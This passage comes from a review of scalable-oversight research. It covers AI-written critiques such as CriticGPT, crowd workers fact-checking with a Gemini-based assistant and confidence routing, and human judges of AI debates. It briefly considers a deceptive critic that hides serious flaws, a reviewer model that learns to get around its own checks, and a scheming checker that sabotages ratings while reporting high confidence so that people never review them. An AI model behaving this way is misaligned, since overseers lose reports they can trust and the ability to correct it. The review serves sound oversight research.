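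The QuALITY result holds up better. Participants had a text they could trust, and the chatbot could direct them to the relevant passage, so they could check its answer by reading that passage themselves. The participants with web search also had trustworthy sources, but they still had to apply a legal rule to the facts of a case, whereas a sentence in a story often settles the question. This kind of help could keep working as the model improves, provided the evaluator can understand the evidence the model points to.

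## AI-written critiques of summaries and code

A critique is an AI-written statement of what is wrong with an output. Like the chatbot that led people to the right passage of a story, it points the evaluator to something they can check. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, give the example of a Python function that should open files only from a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code tested whether the file's path began with those characters. A critic model's critique was that folders whose names start the same way would also pass. A reviewer could easily miss this flaw, but once they know about it, they can confirm it by trying a path such as "/safedir2/passwords".

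The evaluated model produces an answer, and a critic, which may be the same model or another one, lists possible flaws and their locations. The evaluator then checks each listed flaw, discards the false ones and judges the answer by the rest. This saves effort only if checking a listed flaw is easier than finding it, which seems plausible because the evaluator has to check only one part of the answer instead of searching all of it.

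Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, explain the appeal through complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to solve and to check. Suppose an evaluator can't recognise a right answer but can recognise a valid critique. An answer A then passes if

for every possible critique C of A, the evaluator would find C invalid

In principle, this lets people supervise harder problems than they could by judging answers directly. But a single valid critique is enough to reject an answer, so an answer is acceptable only if no valid critique of it exists. Nobody can read every possible critique, so the evaluator has to take the critic's failure to find a flaw as evidence that there is none.

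That inference assumes that the critic can detect and describe the flaw, and will do so. A critic may share the evaluated model's blind spots, and a deceptive one might leave out the flaws that matter most. Checking a critique also isn't always easier than finding the flaw unaided. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a question about how to solve climate change, where a critique could raise economic questions as hard as the original.

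### Flaws in summaries

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested critiques of summaries, each covering what a text says about one topic, such as a story's setting. They trained a model to write both the summaries and the critiques by imitating paid labellers. Other labellers then listed every flaw they could find in a summary and rated the summary from 1 to 7. Some of them saw up to eight of the model's critiques, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

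With the critiques, people listed about 50% more flaws in roughly the same time. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but some were serious. The researchers also wanted errors they knew about in advance, so they asked labellers to write misleading summaries with a flaw that was hard to spot.

| | No help | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model's summaries in which people found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
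| Average rating of the model's summaries | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws listed per misleading summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of listed flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

The planted flaws provide the best evidence, because people with AI assistance caught more of them than similar people did alone. But the assisted people still missed more than half, even though they could read the texts in full.

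The ratings are less convincing. A drop of 0.7 on a seven-point scale is modest, and lower ratings aren't necessarily more accurate, since a list of complaints could lower anyone's opinion of a good summary. A better test would be whether help brought people's ratings closer to those of readers who had studied the text carefully. Any such improvement was probably small, and detecting it would have taken a lot of human reading. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that the task was easy enough that help could make little difference.

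People also listed more invalid flaws. The share of listed flaws that were valid barely changed, but the lists were longer, so, judging from the figures, the number of invalid flaws per misleading summary rose from about 0.23 to 0.39. The experiment included no summaries known to be flawless, so it can't show how often critiques led people to mark down good work.

### Flaws that a model detects but does not explain

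Saunders and colleagues also tried to measure how much their model's critiques left out. They had the model write two summaries and chose between them in two ways. The first used the model's own estimate of whether each summary contained a flaw. The second used the model's critiques, with people judging how serious the flaws they described were. If the first method picks better summaries, the model can detect problems that its critiques don't convey.

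The first method did pick better summaries, and its advantage was about the same for small and large models. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, even of their own summaries, which were harder to fault. But their critiques did not catch up with their ability to detect flaws. On artificial tasks, the gap was positive for logic puzzles but negative for addition and multiple-choice reading questions.

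A positive gap might arise because the model detected a style of writing that often goes with flawed summaries, as a teacher might expect mistakes in an essay with messy handwriting. The gap therefore does not prove that the model identified a specific flaw and left it out.

McAleese and colleagues trained a model to detect whether someone had inserted a bug into a program. In the 10% of cases where this detector was most confidently wrong, their critic models still caught the bug about 54% of the time. The detector was therefore a poor guide to what a model could find, and nobody has a dependable way to measure what a critic misses.

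### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. They used RLHF instead of imitation, so the training depended on people's ability to judge critiques. Contractors may not be able to tell whether an obscure complaint is right, or whether a critique has missed a more serious problem.

To solve this, the researchers had contractors insert the bugs, which they called tampering. A contractor added a subtle bug to a program written by ChatGPT and described it as if they had caught it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The same contractor then ranked several critiques of the altered program, already knowing one bug that a good critique had to mention. These rankings helped train the reward model that scored CriticGPT's critiques.

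The researchers compared CriticGPT with contractors from the pool that labelled ChatGPT's training data. These reviewers had a median of five years' experience with Python, spent about 50 minutes on each review, and could run the code and consult manuals. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who had written them. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to the human ones more than 80% of the time on programs with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on programs with ChatGPT's own mistakes.

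ChatGPT's own mistakes are more realistic than inserted ones, but a person had already caught every one used in the test. The test therefore left out the errors that people miss, which matter most for oversight. McAleese and colleagues also think contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and less because they lacked knowledge or the bugs were difficult. Part of CriticGPT's advantage may have come from thoroughness rather than skill.

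CriticGPT also found problems in ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that labellers had rated flawless. When people reviewed the answers it had flagged, they substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Second raters without critiques gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. This is a promising way to find bad labels, but the 24% figure covers only answers that CriticGPT had selected, and the researchers did not independently establish whether the lower ratings were right.

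### Missed bugs and invented bugs

A critic that makes more complaints catches more bugs, but it also invents more. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance. For each program they generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

A higher λ tends to produce longer critiques, which miss fewer real bugs but contain more false ones. The researchers did not know which value would be best for training, because to find out they would have had to train a separate model on the labels from each.

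The right balance depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe a later OpenAI code reviewer and give a formula for the value of a comment. If p is the chance that the comment is right, S the cost it saves if it is, V the cost of checking it and F the damage from a false alarm, its expected value is p·S − V − (1 − p)·F. The comment is therefore worth making when

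p > (V + F)/(S + F)

Suppose checking a comment takes one hour and a false alarm wastes two more. If catching the bug would save 10 hours, the comment is worth making when it has at least a 25% chance of being right. If catching it would save 100 hours, a 3% chance is enough. Evaluators looking for rare but dangerous flaws should therefore accept far more false alarms than most programmers would.

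OpenAI made the opposite choice for its deployed reviewer. It accepted somewhat more missed bugs so that developers would trust the reviewer's comments and keep using it. For automated checks during training, Trębacz and colleagues prefer a critic that is too sensitive. Human evaluators are a harder case, because someone who has read many false alarms may not check the next comment properly. False alarms can also cause labelling errors. OpenAI acknowledges in *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that trainers sometimes made such errors after seeing bugs that the critic had invented.

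### What the person added to the critic

McAleese and colleagues also had contractors write reviews with CriticGPT's comments already filled in. The results below are for ChatGPT's own mistakes.

| | Person alone | CriticGPT alone | Person with CriticGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often raters preferred it to a person alone | – | 62.8% | 60.4% |
| Coverage of serious problems | Lowest | Higher | About the same as CriticGPT alone |
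| Invented bugs and nitpicks | Fewest | Most | In between |

This is clear uplift, since people wrote more complete reviews with the critic than without it. But it isn't full complementarity, because CriticGPT alone covered serious problems as well as a person and CriticGPT together, and people alone invented fewer bugs. Raters also did not clearly prefer the joint reviews to CriticGPT's, since the two preference rates are within each other's margin of error.

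At the same rate of invented bugs and nitpicks, reviews by contractors working with the critic were more complete than any the researchers could get from the critic alone by changing λ. The contractors improved the reviews mostly by deleting the critic's comments, and less often by adding their own.

A short calculation shows how someone can make a review better without catching more bugs. Let R be the share of bugs that the critic finds, k the share of those that the person keeps, and m the share of the critic's misses that the person finds. Together they catch

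k·R + (1 − R)·m

With invented values of R = 80%, k = 95% and m = 20%, this comes to 76% + 4% = 80%, the same as the critic alone. If the person also deletes half of the false comments, the review is just as complete and more accurate. As the critic improves, R approaches 1 and the person has almost nothing left to find. They can then help mainly by deleting false comments, but only if they can tell them from true ones.

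In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues report a more direct test of whether critiques improve judgement. They gave contractors two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem, only one of which had passed the official tests. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one and could not run the code. Critiques did not significantly help them choose correctly.

The researchers suspect this was because they sampled many solutions to find a correct one but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique. The critic was also an early version without the search over candidates. A better critic might still help. But scalable oversight is meant for this kind of task, and the critic also failed to find the bugs.

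### Reviewers who looked where the AI pointed

Researchers have published few controlled experiments on AI critiques with human evaluators since CriticGPT. In one of the most informative, *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez et al., 2024), 29 professional developers reviewed small programs in which the researchers had planted issues. Some reviews started from scratch, some from a review by GPT-4, and some from a complete list of the planted issues, which the researchers presented as AI-generated.

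| | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues listed at the start (average) | – | 42% | 100% |
| Planted issues in the final review (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Issues of any kind in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |

GPT-4's review made the final reviews longer, but the developers found no more of the planted issues, saved no time and were no more confident. Two independent developers rated the planted issues as more severe, on average, than the extra issues from GPT-4.

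If developers had kept everything GPT-4 found and searched the rest of the code as well as they did alone, they should have caught more issues. If people and GPT-4 missed issues independently, together they would have found about 1 − 0.58 × 0.50, or 71%. That estimate is optimistic because some issues are hard for both, but where developers commented also suggests that they searched less widely when they had GPT-4's review. They mostly commented on the lines it had mentioned, while developers without it covered more of the code and differed more from one another. The readers who missed cancers that an AI tool had not marked may have done something similar.

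The experiment is small, so although the estimated effect of GPT-4's review on the odds of finding a planted issue is almost exactly zero, the uncertainty is wide enough to include halving or doubling them. GPT-4 also had only a one-line prompt and none of CriticGPT's training. Many of the planted issues were faults such as duplicated code, which make a program harder to maintain but don't stop it from working.

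Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after people have submitted their own. People would then still search independently, which seems worth preserving because people and AI often notice different things. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT raised only 10% of the quality issues that human reviewers had raised about the same code changes. About 40% of the other issues it raised were meaningful. People and AI can therefore each add a lot to the other's review, but people would also have many unhelpful AI comments to read. The study did not test people and AI working together, and lists such experiments as future work.

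*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) tried AI critiques in a very small study of scientific peer review. It treats as an open question how to support reviewers without anchoring them to the AI's view.

None of these experiments reports whether weak reviewers gain more from critiques than strong ones. Tufano and colleagues controlled for years of programming experience and found that it had no significant effect on how many planted issues people caught, but they did not test whether experience changed the benefit of the AI review. The closest thing to a comparison by skill is in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025), a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar. Developers there generally preferred to start from an AI review, depending on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was, but their preferences don't show who caught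 more errors.

### Critiques of critiques

If people can't check a critique, another AI critique might help them. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, propose that judging a critique is easier than writing one, and that judging a critique of a critique is easier still. They tested this with 32 annotators on mathematics and English questions that were too hard for most of them. Annotators answered alone or after seeing two answers from a Qwen model, with or without further layers of AI critique.

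| Questions and model | Alone | With two AI answers | With critiques too | With critiques of the critiques too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, smaller model | 44% | 53% | 56% | 55% |
| Mathematics, larger model | 44% | 69% | 70% | 66% |
| English, smaller model | 34% | 59% | 67% | 64% |
| English, larger model | 34% | 67% | 64% | 72% |

Wen, Lou and colleagues conclude that the method makes effective oversight possible, because people usually did better than the AI had at the previous step. But most of the improvement came from seeing the AI's answers. On average, adding critiques raised accuracy by about two points, and the next layer added nothing. The scores are consistent with 64 answers per condition, so a three-point difference would be only two answers.

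The researchers also dropped questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. Its answers to the remaining questions varied, so people could often tell from a disagreement between the two answers that something was wrong. On questions that a model consistently gets wrong, its answers may agree and its critiques may well repeat the mistake.

### Critiques in everyday use

AI critiques of code are now common at work, although this use differs from helping evaluators supply training labels. Trębacz and colleagues report that by October 2025 OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company. Within OpenAI, programmers changed their code in response to about 53% of its comments. This suggests that many of the comments were useful, but programmers may also make harmless changes just to satisfy the reviewer. *(When) Should a Software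 Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) describes an industrial study of 4,335 proposed changes in which developers acted on many AI comments but also reported faulty and irrelevant ones. Changes also took longer on average to close.

OpenAI's reviewer and its code-writing agent use the same underlying model, so Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model is learning to get around its own checks. They compare how often the reviewer's comments lead to changes in code written by the agent (46%) and by people (53%), and consider the reviewer similarly effective on both. This comparison can show whether the reviewer's comments on the agent's code have become less useful, but it can't detect bugs in that code that both the reviewer and programmers miss, because nobody comments on them.

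## Crowd workers checking facts with an AI assistant

An AI assistant can give evaluators a critique, which states the critic's conclusions, or it can give them evidence and let them draw their own. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared these two kinds of help in a study first posted in October 2025 and later revised, in which people checked whether sentences written by Google's model Gemini were true. The researchers also tried having an AI judge most of the sentences and sending people only those where the AI's confidence was low. This combination was more accurate than the AI alone, whereas people working with CriticGPT had covered about as many serious problems as CriticGPT did alone.

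In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk about the project, Bridgers (2024) explained that the team chose fact-checking because it is already hard for people and has clearer right answers than questions of preference. It also suits sandwiching, since the AI was better at it than the raters but worse than expert fact-checkers.

The researchers took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. One example, from an answer about why some lakes are green, is the claim that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae. Three trained fact-checkers had rated each sentence, and the researchers treated their majority verdict as correct. The raters in the experiments were crowd workers from Prolific, selected for general competence but not for skill at checking facts. They could do their own research online, and some also had the AI's help.

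### How the AI checked a sentence

The AI checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that the team had trained on human-written fact-checks. It split a sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they implied about each claim and gave a verdict. To check whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C, it might quote one website on how much adults need (40 mg a day) and another on how much strawberries contain (58.8 mg per 100 g), then conclude that the sentence was accurate. A program confirmed that each quotation matched the search results word for word.

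The team ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted runs, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's verdict, and the share of runs that agreed with it became the AI's confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 runs called a sentence accurate, the AI's verdict was "accurate" with 61% confidence. These scores were fairly reliable because the AI was right more often when its confidence was higher.

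### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

In the first wave of the study, 475 crowd workers checked the sentences without AI. Individual raters were right 75.1% of the time, while the AI was right 87.7% of the time. Each sentence had five or six ratings on average, and taking the majority raised the workers' accuracy to 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%), still below the AI's.

But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues therefore used the raters' verdicts on these sentences and the AI's on the other 1,638, which raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

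The gain is easy to reproduce. If s is the share of sentences that go to people,

gain = s · (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy), with both accuracies measured on those sentences

Here s is 280/1,918, or 14.6%, and people were 10.8 points more accurate than the AI, so the gain is 0.146 × 10.8, or 1.6 points. The same formula gives an upper bound on what any help for the raters could achieve. If they had judged all 280 sentences correctly, the gain would have been 0.146 × 39.5, or 5.8 points, for a total accuracy of 93.5%.

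The rest of the errors were in sentences that people never saw. The published percentages imply roughly these numbers:

| | Sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unsure, so people decided | 280 | 169 | 111 |
| AI confident, so the AI decided | 1,638 | 1,513 | 125 |

More than half of the AI's mistakes were therefore in sentences it was confident about. Sending those sentences to the same raters would not have helped, because the raters' majority verdicts on them were right only about 82% of the time, compared with 92% for the AI. When the raters disagreed with the AI on these sentences, the raters would usually have been wrong.

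The 1.6-point gain may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. But a range of thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the result does not depend on choosing exactly 62%.

### Ten ways to present the AI's work

In the second wave, the researchers divided new and returning raters among ten conditions, with about 72 people in each. One group had no help. Of the other nine, one saw only the AI's search results, and another saw those results and the quotations the AI had selected, which the researchers call evidence. Six saw various combinations of the AI's reasoning, verdicts and confidence. The last saw two full fact-checks from the AI, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.

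The results below are for single raters on the 280 sentences that the AI was unsure about.

| Help | All 280 sentences | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
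| Two opposing fact-checks | 64.9% | No clear change | No clear change |

The paper gives the accuracy of the group without help as 69.3% in a caption, but repeatedly as 67.3% in the appendix. The lower figure also fits the split between right and wrong verdicts. The 45% is an estimate based on the other figures in its row.

Evidence was the only kind of help that significantly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). It raised accuracy when the AI was right and did not detectably lower it when the AI was wrong. Reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy even more when the AI was right, but lowered it so much when the AI was wrong that the overall gain was not significant. In those cases the workers relied too much on the AI, as the BCG consultants did.

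The group without help reached the same verdict as the AI on 71% of the sentences the AI got right and 38% of those it got wrong, a difference of about 33 points. With evidence, the difference grew to 43 points, so people were better at telling the AI's right verdicts from its wrong ones. With reasoning and verdicts, people agreed with the AI more often, but the difference was about 31 points, so they were no better at telling them apart than the group without help.

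Warnings did little to prevent over-reliance. Raters read in several places that the AI's information could be misleading. Some also saw the AI's confidence, but when its verdict was wrong they still did significantly worse than unaided raters, even though the interface described its confidence as low for sentences like these. Showing raters two opposing fact-checks avoided over-reliance but didn't help when the AI was right. This was a weak test of debate, since the team had not trained the model to argue both sides and raters had twice as much text to read as in any other condition.

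### Why evidence did less harm

An AI checker can find good sources and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Someone who sees only the sources can then reach the right conclusion, while someone who sees the AI's reasoning may repeat its mistake. This would explain the pattern, but the researchers sorted sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right. They didn't grade the evidence separately, so they can't say how often wrong verdicts came with good evidence.

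The team took the evidence from a run that had reached the AI's final verdict, so raters did not see a neutral selection. When that verdict was wrong, the quotations came from a checker that had made the same mistake, yet raters did no worse than without help, which makes the result more impressive. But the checker was not deceptive, and a deceptive one could choose accurate quotations that gave a false impression.

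A p-value of 0.023 is only modest support for evidence when nine kinds of help were compared, and evidence didn't do significantly better than most of the others. An earlier experiment makes the finding more credible. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to judge claims that people had written to be hard to check. The workers were right 59% of the time with no help, 73% with passages from Wikipedia and 74% with an explanation by ChatGPT. When ChatGPT was wrong, those with its explanation were right only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for those with the passages and 49% for those with neither.

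Another group saw both the passages and the explanation, and was right 43% of the time when ChatGPT was wrong. The difference between this group and the one that saw only the explanation could be due to chance. Showing people evidence along with a verdict may therefore help less than showing them the evidence alone. Two-sided explanations raised accuracy to 56% when ChatGPT's usual explanation was wrong, but lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% when the usual explanation was right.

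Leaving out the verdict also slows people down. Si and colleagues found that people took about two and a half minutes per claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation. Accepting every ChatGPT verdict would have given 78% accuracy, higher than people averaged with either kind of help. In the DeepMind study, raters were slower with every kind of help than with none, and slowest with search results alone.

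Evidence might also protect people who can see the AI's verdict from relying on it when it is wrong, if the evidence is easy enough to read. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 crowd workers saw an AI's verdicts on eight claims and could open two source documents for each claim on the same page. Nearly two-thirds of them opened both documents for every claim. The workers used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong, and otherwise asked for more research. Written explanations did not significantly change how often they used the verdicts.

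Warren and colleagues conclude that explanations need not cause over-reliance when people have the evidence at hand. They may be right, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show what difference the evidence made. Nobody judged the claims without the AI either, so there is no unaided rate to compare with the 36%. The explanations discouraged some checking. Among people who got no explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55–57% of those who got one.

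### The best combined result

The DeepMind team then combined evidence with routing. They collected a new wave of ratings from raters who had the search results and evidence, with enough ratings per sentence to take a majority. On the 280 doubtful sentences, single raters were right 75.1% of the time and the majority 84.5%. Replacing the earlier verdicts with these majority verdicts raised overall accuracy from 89.3% to 91.3%.

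This is the clearest case of complementarity in an oversight task so far, since the AI alone scored 87.7%. But the evidence may not account for all of the last two points. The 89.3% came from the first wave, and anyone who had taken part before could join the new one, so the raters with evidence may have had more practice. In a still later wave, routing reached 90.3% with unaided raters and 90.5% with raters who had the evidence. These figures suggest that practice contributed a good deal, but they don't show exactly how much, because they rest on fewer ratings per sentence, which makes the majority less reliable.

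Majority voting also improved accuracy more than the AI's help did. In the second wave, evidence made single raters six points more accurate, and taking a majority vote among raters who already had evidence added another nine. A developer could therefore improve judgements as much by paying several people to judge each output as by building them an assistant, provided that those people don't all make the same mistakes.

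### Practised raters gained nothing

The later wave drew on the same pool of raters, many of whom had by then done this task or similar ones for other teams. Without help, individual raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. On the sentences the AI was unsure about, the two kinds of help affected less practised and more practised raters very differently.

| Help | Second wave | Later wave, more practice |
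|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 74.1% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | About 75–76% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 70.0% (with confidence scores as well) |

The figure for practised raters with evidence is estimated from the accuracy of the combined system, and was not significantly higher than the figure without help. Showing them everything, including verdicts and confidence, made them significantly worse (p = 0.004).

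Evidence narrowed the gap between the two waves from about seven points to two or three, mostly by helping the less practised raters. It probably saved them from finding good sources, which the practised raters could do for themselves. The AI's full output closed the gap almost completely, but mainly by making the practised raters worse.

There are possible explanations besides practice. Jain and colleagues compared averages from different waves, so some of the improvement could have come from better raters being more likely to return. Some returning raters had also seen the AI's fact-checks in earlier waves and may have learned from them, in which case the comparison missed a benefit of the assistant. Or the evidence may never have helped as much as the second wave suggested.

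An experiment with bonuses leaves that last possibility open. The researchers offered some raters double pay if at least 80% of their verdicts were right. These raters judged 72.4% of the doubtful sentences correctly with evidence and 68.9% without, but the difference could be due to chance. Raters with evidence were slightly more accurate than those with no help in all three comparisons, but the advantage was clear in only one.

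The bonus made unaided raters more accurate on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1%, up from 61.4%), which suggests that some of their errors came from lack of effort. But even with the bonus, raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did much worse on those sentences than unaided raters, so a lack of incentive doesn't fully explain why they followed wrong verdicts.

The contrast between the waves matters for scalable oversight because developers will likely need better evaluators as models improve, yet help that works for beginners may not help better evaluators, or may even make them worse. Tests of an assistant on newly recruited crowd workers could therefore overstate how much it would help the people who end up doing the job. Jain and colleagues call complementarity "a moving target" and conclude that developers will have to keep adapting both the help and the threshold for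 involving people.

### What happens when the AI improves

Routing works only where people are still better than the AI. In the pooled experiments, this is also where people and AI did best together. The raters were worse than the checker across the whole set, but the researchers found a subset where the raters were better.

A better checker could remove that advantage. If it got 75% of the same 280 sentences right, replacing its verdicts with the first wave's unaided majority verdicts would lower overall accuracy by about half a point. The developer could send people fewer sentences, but even if people were ten points more accurate than the AI on 3% of all sentences, routing would raise overall accuracy by only 0.3 points.

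The developer also has to know which sentences those are, so the checker's confidence matters a lot. Repeated checks have the same weakness as cross-examining a chatbot, because a checker that makes the same mistake in all 50 runs appears confident.

Jain and colleagues give good reasons for keeping people involved even if AI checkers become more accurate. People's values change, and they may have to be asked what they want in new situations. A capable AI checker might also scheme and sabotage its ratings. But sending people only the claims the AI is unsure about offers little protection against sabotage, since a scheming checker could report high confidence in the ratings it had sabotaged. A developer worried about this would need people to inspect some confident verdicts too, and those people would have to be better fact-checkers than these crowd workers.

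### The same method on other tasks

Fact-checking may have been an unusually good task for routing. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tested routing on a wider range of tasks in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, a project directed by Jain. The questions covered specialist knowledge, facts, long documents, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be behaving deceptively. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, and the raters were again from Prolific. This time the researchers chose the thresholds on one part of the data and tested them on another.

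The AI alone was right 68.9% of the time, and the raters' majority answer was right 49.9% of the time. Routing raised the total to 69.3%, but the study was far too small to distinguish this 0.4-point gain from chance. On the factual questions, routing raised accuracy from 86.7% to 88.3%. This is the same 1.6-point gain as in the DeepMind study, but it amounts to three questions out of 180.

People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions. Sending people only those questions would have added 8.9 points of accuracy, but the actual method added less than a twentieth of that, mainly because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. A better way of choosing which questions to send to people could have added far more, even if the people got no better.

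The researchers also gave raters the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each, on the questions where the AI was least confident. Individual raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the AI alone scored 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points when the AI's main answer was right and a statistically insignificant 5.3 points when it was wrong. The help therefore rarely enabled raters to catch the AI's mistakes. Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance, but that term fits less well because raters did no worse on the questions the AI got wrong than they had alone.

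In another condition, the AI divided each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and asked people the rest. This helped on some questions about facts and long documents, but it failed completely on the small number of deception transcripts. The AI had asked about the conversation's topic, such as gardening advice, and never about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. An evaluator who answers only the questions an AI selects can miss a problem that the AI never raises.

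The deception transcripts are the closest of these tasks to safety oversight. In one set, people were slightly more accurate than the AI (83.3% versus 81.7%), and they tended to notice manipulation while the AI noticed technical threats. But across the deception tasks, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones, so it couldn't help decide which transcripts people should read.

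## People judging debates between AI systems

In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than either decides which is right. The crowd workers who read two opposing fact-checks saw only the opening of a debate, because neither side replied to the other. In most experiments with full debates, judges were more accurate than they were alone and more accurate than people who questioned a single adviser. But none of these experiments shows that judges did better than they would have by accepting the stronger model's own answer.

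### Why a lie should be harder to defend than to expose

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having two of them debate before a human judge. The judge's verdict sets the reward, and one system's gain is the other's loss, so each has a reason to expose anything false in the other's case.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a person asking two AI systems where to go on holiday. The first recommends Alaska, and the second recommends Bali because it is warmer. The first replies that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The person might not have thought of any of these points, but can understand each one once a system raises it. If the first system recommends a poor destination, it loses to an opponent that names a better one, so its best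 strategy is to recommend the best destination it knows.

A critique, such as one of CriticGPT's comments on code, is like the first reply in a debate. A false critique can mislead someone who can't check it, but in a debate the other system can explain what is wrong with it. A right answer therefore needs a convincing reply to each objection, but it doesn't have to look flawless to the judge.

Irving and colleagues show how debate could help a judge settle questions the judge couldn't answer alone. Suppose a system states how many prime numbers there are below a billion, and the judge can only add and test whether a single number is prime. The system must also give the count for each half of the range. If the two counts add up to a false total, at least one of them is false. The opponent points to that half, and the system must split it in the same way. After about 30 rounds, they are arguing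 about one number, which the judge can test. With perfect play, a judge limited to quick calculations could settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that includes problems that would take far too long to solve directly.

Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. The debate about primes ends in a test that the judge cannot get wrong, and few real arguments end that way. Their central claim is that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that experiments must establish whether this holds in a given setting. The claim could fail if a lie is short and its refutation is long, or if people respond to something other than the truth of an argument. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), a study of 369 people, found that arguments designed to exploit cognitive biases shifted verdicts towards the side that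 used them by about nine percentage points on average.

### An adviser who is wrong half the time

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, a method introduced by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. A single adviser, the consultant, is randomly assigned the right or the wrong answer and argues for it, and the judge can ask questions. The researchers meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which a model has learned to sound right and nobody argues against it.

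With h and f again as the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers,

accuracy in consultancy = ½·h + ½·(1 − f) = ½ + (h − f)/2

In consultancy, a judge who always believes the AI scores 50%, because the AI argues for the wrong answer half the time. Consultancy is therefore a good test of whether judges can tell right advice from wrong. But comparing debate with consultancy can make debate look more useful than it is, because a model worth supervising is usually right much more than half the time. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this may be true of models trained with RLHF.

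Suppose a judge picks the right side in 80% of debates but, with a single adviser, accepts 90% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones.

| How often the adviser is right | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts every answer | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Judge questions the adviser | 70% | 80% | 86% |
| Judge hears a debate | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The last row stays the same because both answers get an advocate, regardless of how often the model would have chosen the right one. Debate does much better than both alternatives in the first column, which is the comparison made in experiments with assigned consultants. By the last column, it does worse than both.

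The main experiments with people compare debate with a consultant who is wrong half the time, but there are fairer comparisons. One is open consultancy, in which the consultant argues for the answer it believes. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) approximated this by keeping only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the one the model gave when asked directly. The chatbot experiments by Recchia and colleagues were roughly of this kind, and people in them scored lower than they would have by deferring to the chatbot. Another fairer comparison is double consultancy, from *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). It shows the judge a case for each answer but no replies, so any advantage debate has over it must come from the replies. Both 2024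 papers used AI judges.

### Stories the judge could not read

The first experiments found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 crowd workers had 90 seconds to answer a question about a long story from QuALITY, the reading test Bowman and colleagues also used. The workers were more accurate when they saw quotations picked out by people who had read the story, but adding an argument for each answer did not improve their accuracy further.

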